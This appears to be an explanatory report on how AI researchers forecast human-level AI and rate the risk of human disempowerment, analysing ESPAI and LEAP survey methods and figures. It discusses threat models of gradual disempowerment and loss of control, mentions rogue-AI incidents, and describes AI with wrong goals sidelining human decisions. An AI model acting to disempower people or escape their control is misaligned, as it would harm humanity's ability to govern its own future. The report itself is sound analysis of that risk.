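# How many AI researchers expect AI to outcompete humans, and why some think this will be accepted too late to act

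## What the claim says and how belief in it can be measured

Several of the largest companies in artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, aim to build systems that match people across most intellectual work. Some researchers and writers expect them to succeed, leaving humans with far less of the world's work and power, or none. A stronger version of this view adds that many AI researchers already expect this in private, and that society at large will accept it only when little can still be done.

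The statements about opinion matter for policy because a government that waits for wide agreement before acting will fail if that agreement comes too late. If agreement comes in time, a government that acts early spends money and political effort on a problem that people would understand better later.

### Three predictions in one

The view combines three predictions: that people will build advanced AI, that this AI will outcompete humans, and that wide acceptance of the danger will come too late. Some people hold all three, but a person can accept some without accepting the others.

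Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairman of the company AMI Labs, has no doubt that people will build machines that surpass human intelligence. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) wrote that machines will eventually do so in all domains, and added: "We should welcome that not fear it." He compared future assistants to a staff of smart people working for us. He gave no early date for machines surpassing us, since he also argued that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, cannot reach human level without a major redesign. Panda (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, reported that he still expected machines to overtake people "at some point" and that he described the systems worth building now as amplifiers of human ability. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*,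 reported in October that he was still not alarmed, and also covered his response to recent incidents with rogue AI.

LeCun rejects the idea that greater intelligence leads to greater power. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he holds that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". He argues that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become its boss, and that humans would likewise stay on top of smarter machines because humans want to be on top. But a company has a hold over a clever employee, because it can dismiss them and they need the salary. LeCun's opponents dispute whether people would keep that kind of hold over machines that did most of the work.

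The economist Robin Hanson expects AI to displace humans to a large extent, but doubts that the warning will come too late. His essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* describes what he considers the natural default future, in which many competing suppliers sell AI, its abilities rise gradually, and it slowly displaces humans on specific tasks, while people deal with most problems as they appear. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he said that AI would be "a big fraction of the world when it shows up", but he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late to respond.

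Hanson's reason is that innovation mostly arrives in many small steps. He granted that if one system suddenly appeared, fully formed and beyond anyone's influence, people could act only beforehand, and since nobody could predict when it would appear, they would have to start at once. He and those who urge early action therefore disagree mainly about how abruptly AI improves. In 2019 he also guessed that human-level AI was at least a century away, which far fewer people would defend today. But gradual progress could give warning on a shorter schedule too, provided that people can respond as fast as the signs accumulate. Hanson is an imperfect example because the displacement he describes is economic, task by task, and he does not expect AI to seize control.

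### What counts as advanced AI

Interpreting a forecast requires the exact wording of the question. The most cited wording comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers told respondents to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is itself an advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." A parallel question, also about feasibility, concerned full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better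 and more cheaply than human workers.

Both definitions therefore describe what machines could do. HLMI might exist in one laboratory while most people keep their jobs, because firms have not yet bought it, the law forbids its use, or customers prefer a person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report drafted mostly by language models and published by the research organisation RAND, describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the questionnaire contained no such requirement. The report also uses the name HLMI for a much lower bar from an older survey, which is doing most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person.

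Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an even looser term. It roughly means AI that matches capable humans across most intellectual work, but Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions from forecasts and industry, including HLMI. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying how much "most" is. Another definition compares AI with the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A third uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores systems in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, scored 57 per cent. Others require a system to pursue its own goals or automate AI research. A machine could meet the economic definition without independently pursuing goals, which is the ability that worries safety researchers most.

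Superintelligence is a higher threshold than any of these. It means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, whereas HLMI requires only that machines beat human workers on both quality and cost, even if by a slim margin.

Even when forecasters share a definition, they may have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is used in ordinary products and workflows, and when it measurably affects society. They note that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. AI may spread faster, since companies can deliver software almost instantly, but predicting that it will outcompete humans still requires predicting that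 it will be used, not just that it can be built.

### Losing work and losing control

In this report, AI outcompetes humans when it wins work, resources or influence from them by doing the same things better or more cheaply. This requires no hostility or intention. A supermarket, for example, can replace its cashiers with scanners without any hostility towards the cashiers.

The word "outcompete" covers two outcomes that need separate evidence. In economic displacement, employers and customers choose machines because their work is cheaper or better. In loss of control, people can no longer decide what happens to them, whether through votes, ownership, orders or force. The extreme form of this is severe disempowerment, a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future, which Grace and colleagues group with extinction in their questions. If LeCun's imagined staff does everything better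 than its employer, it has outcompeted the employer for the work, but the employer is still in charge.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that displacement could lead to loss of control without any AI system plotting to seize power. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people's labour, and that a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly describes people losing control through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions that each save time or money. According to the University of Toronto's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, David Duvenaud,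 a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, sees agency and institutions as at risk, as well as jobs.

Hanson replies in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that competition limits such harm. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would notice and replace it, and people facing a clever AI would have AI advisers of their own. This argument works well for the taxi firm, but it is less clear that it answers the worry about states and taxes, where people may lose influence even if every machine does its job as instructed. Either way, a forecast of cheap machine labour does not establish that displacement leads to loss of control, which needs a separate argument.

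### Expectation, worry, importance and beliefs about others

An opinion study can measure what people expect, how worried they are, how important the issue is to them, or what they think other people believe. A change in one of these doesn't necessarily come with a change in the others.

Researchers measure expectation when they ask for a date or a probability, but the question may still be conditional. When Grace and colleagues asked how good or bad the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be, they told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50 per cent chance of ever existing, and a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, would answer 10 per cent, although their overall probability of catastrophe from HLMI is 5 per cent.

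Worry differs from expectation because it combines how likely an event seems with how bad it would be. Suppose, as a simplification, that worry equals probability multiplied by harm. One person gives an outcome a 5 per cent chance and rates the harm at 100. Another gives it a 50 per cent chance and rates the harm at 10. Both have a worry score of 5, so they would give the same answer in a poll about worry even though their probability estimates differ tenfold. At the extreme, LeCun is certain that machines will surpass people, but such a poll would count him as unworried. Someone who thinks this improbable may still worry about it a great deal.

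Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, from "no concern" to "extreme concern". The list separated economic powerlessness after near-full automation from AI systems with wrong goals reducing the role of humans in decisions. A respondent might choose "extreme concern" because a scenario looked likely, disastrous, or both, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't distinguish between these reasons.

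We can tell how much an issue matters to someone only when it competes with other concerns. The same survey included an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Most respondents in 2023 called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Similarly, a voter can worry about AI but choose a candidate for other reasons.

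Second-order beliefs, or beliefs about what other people believe, are the hardest of the four to find in surveys. The closest question Grace and colleagues asked researchers was how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. The answers show what researchers think of other people's reasons, but not how many of their colleagues they believe are concerned. Surveyors could measure second-order beliefs directly by asking each researcher to guess what share of the field expects HLMI by a given year, then comparing the guesses with the field's actual answers. A large gap could point to pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view and wrongly think that most others do not. Common knowledge is a stronger condition, in which everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end.

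Ordinary testimony tends to mix these together. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sober words for the press and express fear in private. The post claims that others think this outcome is possible, that they are afraid, and that they understate their fear in public. It gives no probability or count. It is evidence that some insiders hold such views, but it cannot show how common those views are.

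### When acceptance comes too late

"Too late" needs a standard. Action succeeds in time only if

*date of wide acceptance + response time ≤ date on which the window for intervention closes.*

The date of wide acceptance is the day by which enough of the people who must agree to a measure treat the danger as real. Who those people are depends on the measure. A treaty needs the agreement of several governments, while a pause at one company needs that of its leadership. People can accept the danger without knowing when it will arrive. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says there is a strong chance that nobody will know when smarter-than-human AI is coming until it is too late for the international community to act, and concludes that people must act while still uncertain.

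Response time is the period between acceptance of the claim and a measure taking effect. It includes negotiation, legislation, technical work and enforcement, so it continues after a law is passed until the law is enforced.

The window for intervention is the period in which a given measure would still prevent the outcome it is aimed at, so each measure has its own window. Sarma and colleagues observe that governments have more time to adjust labour policy because it can follow economic changes as they appear. Safety measures have to follow capabilities, since a dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used. A window may also close well before the harm is obvious. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scenario in which people come to depend on automated systems and lose the skills they would need to take charge again. By the time they want control back, the measures that would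 have preserved it no longer work.

Whether acceptance comes early or late therefore does not settle whether the pessimists are right, since a fast response could make up for late acceptance. The quantities also affect one another. A warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe, might lead to earlier acceptance and a faster response, while growing dependence on AI would slow the response.

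Preparing too early also has drawbacks. In the interview with AI Impacts, Hanson imagined people in the year 1000 being told to prepare for nuclear war, and called it crazy to build up a field of research so far ahead of its use. His rule was that the time needed to build the field should roughly match the time until someone needs it. People who want action now can accept that rule, but they disagree with him about how much time is left.

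### Which evidence bears on which part

Surveys are the right way to test the claim that many researchers expect advanced AI, but they are weaker evidence of whether it will arrive. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill in forecasting, and nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Confidential surveys and testimony from inside the companies can reveal what researchers say only in private, but testimony cannot show what share of researchers hold a view.

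Survey answers about disempowerment record only opinions about whether AI will outcompete humans. The case for the claim rests on arguments about competition and on what happens in workplaces and institutions as they adopt AI.

The part of the claim about late acceptance has the most scattered evidence. Public polls can show how widely people accept that AI will outcompete humans, provided that pollsters asked what people expect. Theory and experiments offer evidence on why people who share a belief may still fail to act on it, and past warnings give some idea of how long a response takes. Polls can't show when it will be too late to act, because that depends on how fast AI improves and how hard its use is to reverse, regardless of what people believe.

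## Surveys of AI researchers: when they expect human-level AI

The best-known evidence on what AI researchers expect is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts ran the latest wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 wave. Both dates depend on who was invited, how the question was worded and how the answers were averaged, and some of these choices change the result by decades.

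### Whom AI Impacts asks

AI Impacts surveys people who published in the previous year at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, emailing each person whose address it can find. The 2022 survey covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and surveys since 2023 have covered six venues. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 authors and received 2,778 responses. For the latest survey, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 for analysis.

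Each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire because the survey software assigns most questions at random. In 2023, the HLMI forecast therefore used answers from 1,714 people, and the FAOL forecast used answers from 774. Random assignment should make each group resemble the whole sample, so if two groups see different wordings of a question and give very different answers, the wording is probably the reason.

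The timing questions have two versions. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents say how many years it will be until HLMI is 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely. In the fixed-years version, they say how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent gets the same version throughout.

The two wordings produce different forecasts, although they should reveal the same beliefs. In 2023 the forecast from the fixed-probabilities group reached 50 per cent after 17 years, and the forecast from the fixed-years group after 34. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis for the AI Impacts website, shows a similar difference in the raw answers. The median respondent asked for a year put the 50 per cent point 20 years away, in 2043, while the median respondent asked for a probability for 2043 said 30 per cent.

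### From three answers to one date

Each respondent supplies three points, for example 10 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2080. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to these points, using the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves whose shape depends on two numbers. The fitted curve gives *Fᵢ(t)*, the probability that respondent *i* places on HLMI being feasible by year *t*. They then average the probabilities of all *N* respondents for each year:

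*F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N*

The headline date is the year in which *F(t)* reaches 50 per cent.

"50 per cent by 2042" means that the researchers' estimates of the chance of HLMI by 2042 average 50 per cent. It doesn't show how many of them expect HLMI by then. Suppose only three people answered, with Asha giving HLMI a 90 per cent chance by 2042, Boris 35 per cent and Carmen 25 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, but only Asha thinks HLMI is more likely than not by then. If they had answered 60, 55 and 35 per cent, the average would be the same, but two of the three would think it more likely than not.

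Boris might reach 50 per cent in 2050 and Carmen in 2065. If the analyst took the median probability for each year instead of the average, the combined forecast would match Boris's, and the headline date would be 2050. Adamczewski prefers the median, though with "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He objects more strongly to the gamma curve, because it cannot pass exactly through three arbitrary points. One respondent thought a milestone was 90 per cent likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98 per cent. However, when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curve with curves that matched every answer, the combined forecast hardly changed.

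Adamczewski is most confident that the results should show how much respondents disagree. The published graphs include a narrow band around the average, which shows how precisely the survey measures that average. Readers can easily mistake the band for the range of opinion, which is much wider. When he pooled the answers on tasks and occupations, a quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1 per cent chance of being feasible by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60 per cent.

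### Four waves, and two questions that should agree

The table gives the year in which each combined forecast reaches 50 per cent. The dates for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

| Wave | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
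| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The same researchers' forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay, moved earlier by only one year on average. Tasks already expected soon had less room to move, but a 13-year jump still suggests that respondents never had a firm idea of how far away HLMI was.

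In the 2023 forecast, HLMI also had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. Respondents had to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", so the forecast excludes the possibility that, for example, a world war halts the field. The median respondent gave machines vastly better than humans in every profession a 10 per cent chance of existing within two years of HLMI and a 60 per cent chance within thirty.

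A poll from before ESPAI produced a similar date for an easier target. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their paper *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported that the median respondent expected the chance of this to reach 50% between 2040 and 2050.

The FAOL column is harder to explain. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. Yet in every wave the date for occupations has been more than half a century later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but the questionnaire suggests some possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included the assumption about undisrupted science. Before the FAOL question, respondents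 dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. The word "task" may also suggest something small and well defined, while "surgeon" suggests a whole person with years of training.

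Opinion about FAOL is also more polarised. Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 clustered near zero and near certainty. Averaging these clusters can produce a 50 per cent date that hardly any respondent had in mind.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of the same one and pools them with equal weight. With his other changes, this gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. Pooling at least prevents people from quoting whichever date suits them. He found seven academic works that cited either date from the 2023 wave. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both, so the public picture of what researchers think leans towards the earlier date.

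But 2073 is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers, and nothing shows that the two are wrong by the same amount. Another result from 2023 favours the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own areas had come towards human level since they started working in them. Extending those rates forward gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years of the HLMI forecast and far from the 93 of the FAOL forecast. But this calculation covers one area at a time, and the last area to reach human level might take much longer than the typical one. The table is much better evidence that researchers' expectations have moved earlier since 2022 on both questions than it is for any exact year.

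### The people who did not answer

One in ten people invited to the latest wave of ESPAI replied, down from 17 per cent in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 per cent, but the expected rate for surveys with over 20,000 invitations was around 10 per cent. ESPAI's rate is therefore ordinary for its size, but its results could still be biased if the people who replied think differently from those who didn't.

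A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online summary of the 2023 results, argued that many AI researchers seem unconcerned about the risks and that such people may never have opened the survey. Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation gave them little reason to stay away. It described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95 per cent reached the end, so few people quit because of the content. Only 7.6 per cent said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so people with a special interest in the subject did not dominate the sample.

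AI Impacts also looked up details of people who did not reply. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia responded at 84 per cent of the average rate and expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a sample with a proportionate share of them would have given a slightly earlier date.

These checks make a large distortion less likely, but they mostly cover characteristics that someone can look up, such as gender or place of study. In 2024 AI Impacts also gave people who did not want to take part a link to explain why. Only twelve replied, too few to indicate much about the views of the nearly 18,000 people who did not take the survey. Two of the twelve said that one of their reasons was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may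 attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the forecast dates too early.

According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks AI Impacts probably invited too few staff from the frontier companies, which build the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. These staff see new models before anyone else. Including more of them would probably make the predicted dates earlier, though how much earlier is unclear. The answers were also about 21 months old when they were published, so they don't reflect anything released in 2025 or 2026.

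### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) offers more recent forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also surveys superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Repeating questions to a panel can show how views change within months, whereas ESPAI's surveys have been a year or more apart.

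In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This standard is demanding because AI that fell short in even one such occupation would not qualify, but it excludes physical jobs such as plumbing and surgery, which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

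The condition makes these dates earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), so their unconditional 50 per cent year would be later. The 2050 date is therefore not directly comparable with ESPAI's 2042, which has no such condition.

Forecasts about vague events are hard to settle, so the Forecasting Research Institute asks what its panel will say when the time comes, hence the phrase "most panellists will agree". In its first LEAP report, in 2025, it asked experts what share of panellists would say that the world of 2030 most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the report presented as the probability of rapid progress. Critics including the pseudonymous writer titotal objected, and the institute corrected the wording, according to the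 discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

The critics were right that the share of panellists expected to call progress rapid is different from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a panellist is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 per cent of her colleagues to see it as rapid. She should answer 23 per cent, although she gives rapid progress no chance. Another panellist might think there is a 23 per cent chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and that otherwise no one will. He should also answer 23 per cent, so their answers don't show the difference between their views.

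The 2026 question avoids this confusion because a majority of the panel either agrees that AGI exists or doesn't, so the answer is a real probability. But it is the probability that specialists will accept that AGI exists. An expert who thinks AGI will exist in 2042 and that the panel will argue about it for eight years should answer 2050. The question therefore mixes the arrival of AGI with its acceptance, and a long delay between the two is part of what the pessimists fear.

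### How good past forecasts have been

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2042. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents disagree so much that most of them must be far from the truth, though the average of many poor guesses is sometimes good. Shorter-term forecasts offer a partial test. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

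One of its questions, for example, asks about a measure from the research organisation METR, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model can complete with a given rate of success. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the best result at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute in May, put the recent doubling time for this measure at 4.2 months. At that pace, the figure would double twice by the end of December, to 6 hours.

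The difference grows for forecasts further ahead. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster chose 2028. If the recent trend continues, that would happen in early 2027. Experts may have good reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, and most of them probably answered before METR added its measurement of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May. But if progress doesn't slow that much, their median forecast will have underestimated it.

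Researchers' forecasts can also be too early. Of 18 tasks that appeared in the 2016 wave of ESPAI, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15. This compares forecasts with each other rather than with actual outcomes, but it suggests that the 2016 respondents expected many of the tasks too soon.

Accuracy about next year's benchmarks is also a poor guide to who is right about HLMI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted the developments of 2025 about equally well, and the second group's slight advantage was not statistically significant. People can agree on how fast test scores will rise but disagree about whether high scores lead to machines that can do everyone's work. Experts can also disagree widely on narrow questions. Sarma and colleagues report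 that a quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI will solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 per cent.

### How few say never

Researchers who get the fixed-probabilities wording of ESPAI's question about when HLMI will be feasible can answer "never" instead of giving a number. Grace and colleagues recorded such answers in 2023 as 100 million years, so the average answer can be used to estimate roughly how many there were. About 850 people were asked the HLMI question this way, and a single "never" among them would raise the average by more than 100,000 years. In Adamczewski's tables, the average wait until HLMI is 50 per cent likely is about 1,300 years, so apparently nobody answered "never". For a 90 per cent chance, the average is 457,000 years, which suggests that about four people did, or half a per cent. The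 same calculation for FAOL gives about 1 per cent. These estimates assume that Adamczewski's data use the same code for "never", but even if every very large number came from a sceptic, there would be very few sceptics.

More recent but weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article from Romania, covers a survey of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews conducted in October 2026. Only 3.9 per cent, or four people, said that AGI cannot be built, while 22.3 per cent said that it already exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, a far lower bar than HLMI. Just over half thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental discovery, so researchers who think it is possible don't necessarily expect current methods to achieve it.

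The median respondent who received the fixed-years wording in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50 per cent chance within 40 years, and at least 85 per cent of respondents gave it a chance of 10 per cent or more. For full automation of labour (FAOL), the median was 10 per cent within 50 years. The claim that many AI researchers expect machines to eventually surpass people at every task is well supported, but the share who expect it within twenty years is about half on one wording of the HLMI question and less than half on the other.

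This expectation is also hard to call private. Respondents answer anonymously, which should make them more candid, but AI Impacts publishes the results. According to the *FAQ*, the paper on the first survey wave was the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

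## Surveys of AI researchers: whether they expect AI to displace or disempower people

No large survey of AI researchers appears to have asked outright whether AI will outcompete humans. The closest evidence comes from questions about what machines could do, whether people could control them, and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In the latest wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Someone who gives this outcome a 10 per cent chance thinks it probably won't happen, though news reports often present such figures as a prediction that it will.

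### The closest questions

Anyone who expects high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) expects machines that could do any job better and more cheaply than people. But the question is about feasibility, so the answers don't show whether employers would choose the machines or what work would remain for people.

AI Impacts reported that at least a third of respondents in the 2023 wave thought each of eleven scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. In one of these scenarios, near-full automation makes most people economically powerless. It is unknown how many of the respondents concerned about this scenario expected it to happen.

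AI Impacts has also asked about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that people might have no time to adjust. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent in 2016 gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of HLMI. The middle half of the answers ranged from 1 to 25 per cent. The median was still 10 per cent in 2023, even though the forecast date for HLMI was 14 years earlier than in 2016.

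AI Impacts asks about loss of control only in cases that end in catastrophe. Each respondent sees one of three versions of the question. The first asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second adds a deadline of 100 years. The third asks how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" is to cause the same outcome. A respondent who expects machines to do nearly all the work while people stay safe, rich and in charge should answer zero, whichever version they see.

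### What researchers answered

In 2023 the median answer to the general wording was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. In the latest wave, which AI Impacts published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio. Of the 1,489 people who answered across all three wordings, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

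Opinion probably changed much less than the median, which doubled. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so many say 5 or 10 per cent and few say 7. The median is therefore likely to jump from 5 to 10 when the share answering 10 or more rises from slightly under half to slightly over half. That share was 51 per cent, so the combined median would have been below 10 if two in every hundred respondents had said 5 instead of 10. The mean, which is less sensitive to such small changes, rose by only about two percentage points.

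The wording also affects the answers. In 2023 the median estimate was 10 per cent when the question mentioned losing control of AI, compared with 5 per cent for the general question. The first figure should not be higher, because any catastrophe that results from losing control of AI is also a catastrophe that AI causes. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but mentioning control probably made a catastrophe easier to imagine. AI Impacts concludes only that researchers' median estimate of the risk is at least 5 per cent.

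Answers vary far more between researchers than between wordings of the question. The commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles for the December 2024 answers as 1, 10 and 25 per cent, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more, in some cases up to 100. Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". That slightly overstates the disagreement, since about three-quarters of respondents gave a chance of at least 1 per cent, which is not negligible when the outcome is the end of human control over the future.

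### "A 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone"

The ESPAI question covered both human extinction and futures in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses its power, so it is misleading to shorten the result to "researchers say there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone". AI Impacts does not know how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, but it suspects the share is small, and some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments. The 10 per cent figure is also the middle of a very wide range of answers, not an estimate that researchers agree on.

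Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* made both mistakes with the 2023 figures. It also called the 5 per cent the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", though the general wording, which produced that figure, doesn't mention control. Academic writers make similar errors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes 14.4 per cent, the 2023 mean for the wording with the 100-year deadline, as the average "extinction risk" and doesn't mention disempowerment.

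The L.A. Times published *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* in September 2026, the same month AI Impacts published its latest results. The number in the headline came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent. The median ESPAI respondent also gave 10 per cent, but for a much broader outcome with no deadline. The survey doesn't confirm Hubinger's estimate, because a researcher could give 10 per cent in the survey and still think that extinction within a decade is very unlikely.

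### Why most of the same people are hopeful

Before giving a probability for catastrophe alone, respondents divide 100 per cent between five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists (48 per cent), or about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33), still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Most of the pessimists likewise gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. So researchers who report a serious risk of catastrophe often expect AI to do more good than harm.

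Researchers are also divided on how fast AI should advance. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked them in 2024 what global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 per cent. Someone may consider AI dangerous and still want it sooner, perhaps because it could cure diseases, or because they doubt that anyone would use the extra time to make it safer. Researchers agreed more about safety research, which 72 per cent wanted society to prioritise more than it does now.

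The strongest apparent conflict with ESPAI comes from a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024, a few months before the latest ESPAI wave. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who report it in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, suspected that a few powerful voices were dominating the public debate with extreme promises and threats. According to Portfolio, only 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Karanam, a member of the team, concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about it.

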